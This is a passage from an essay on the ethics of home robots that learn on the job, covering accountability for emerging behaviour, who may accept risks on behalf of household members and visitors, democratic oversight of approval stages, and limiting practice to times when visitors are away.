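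The roadmap also calls for every change to a robot's hardware or software to be traceable to somebody. That is simple when the maker issues an update, but harder when a robot learns at home and changes its own software every day. Araiza-Illan and colleagues want people to be accountable for emerging behaviour too, but do not explain how. They list remaining gaps, including the lack of a system for reporting irresponsible practices and of test facilities for ethical harms. They expect that working out how to trade values off against one another will take longest. They also admit that most of them work in rich Western countries, and that people elsewhere might set different priorities.

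### Who may accept a risk for somebody else

In each of van Lier and colleagues' stages, some people accept a risk that others will bear. Developers and experts accept it before the robot leaves the laboratory, and the buyer accepts it for everyone who lives in or visits the house. Van Lier and colleagues say that whether a risk is justified depends partly on who has the power to accept it, but they don't say who should oversee the stages. If the company both appointed the experts and decided whether to follow their advice, the procedure would add little to the company's own opinion of its product.

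Van de Poel would require approval by a democratically legitimate body. An elected parliament cannot examine every kitchen robot, but it could set up a regulator that approves each stage and publishes its reasons. Because a majority may impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few people, he also requires that those exposed have a say, be able to withdraw and receive a fair share of the benefits. Araiza-Illan and colleagues set a similar standard: everyone affected should have sufficient reason to accept how a robot behaves, even when it overrides their interests. For example, a resident who uses a wheelchair has no such reason if the robot puts pans by the door only to save the cook a few steps.

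Inside a home, adults who understand the risk can accept it for themselves. Parents can accept some risks for their children, as they do when they take them to a playground. It is less clear that they can accept the risks of an experiment for a neighbour's child who comes to play, or for a cleaner who would lose her job if she refused to work near the robot. Araiza-Illan and colleagues regard even getting bystanders' consent to be recorded by a robot's cameras as an unsolved practical problem.

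One way to keep visitors out of a robot's training would be to have it practise new skills only when they are away. While they are present, it would use only skills that had passed the earlier stages. The neighbour's child would then face about the same risk as from any other tested appliance. The robot would learn slowly in a home with many visitors, and it would need a reliable way of detecting when somebody had arrived. This arrangement does not work for a baby who lives in the house, because she is nearly always at home. Her parents have to decide for her, and they cannot do so sensibly unless the maker tells them what its robots have learned to do in other homes with babies.
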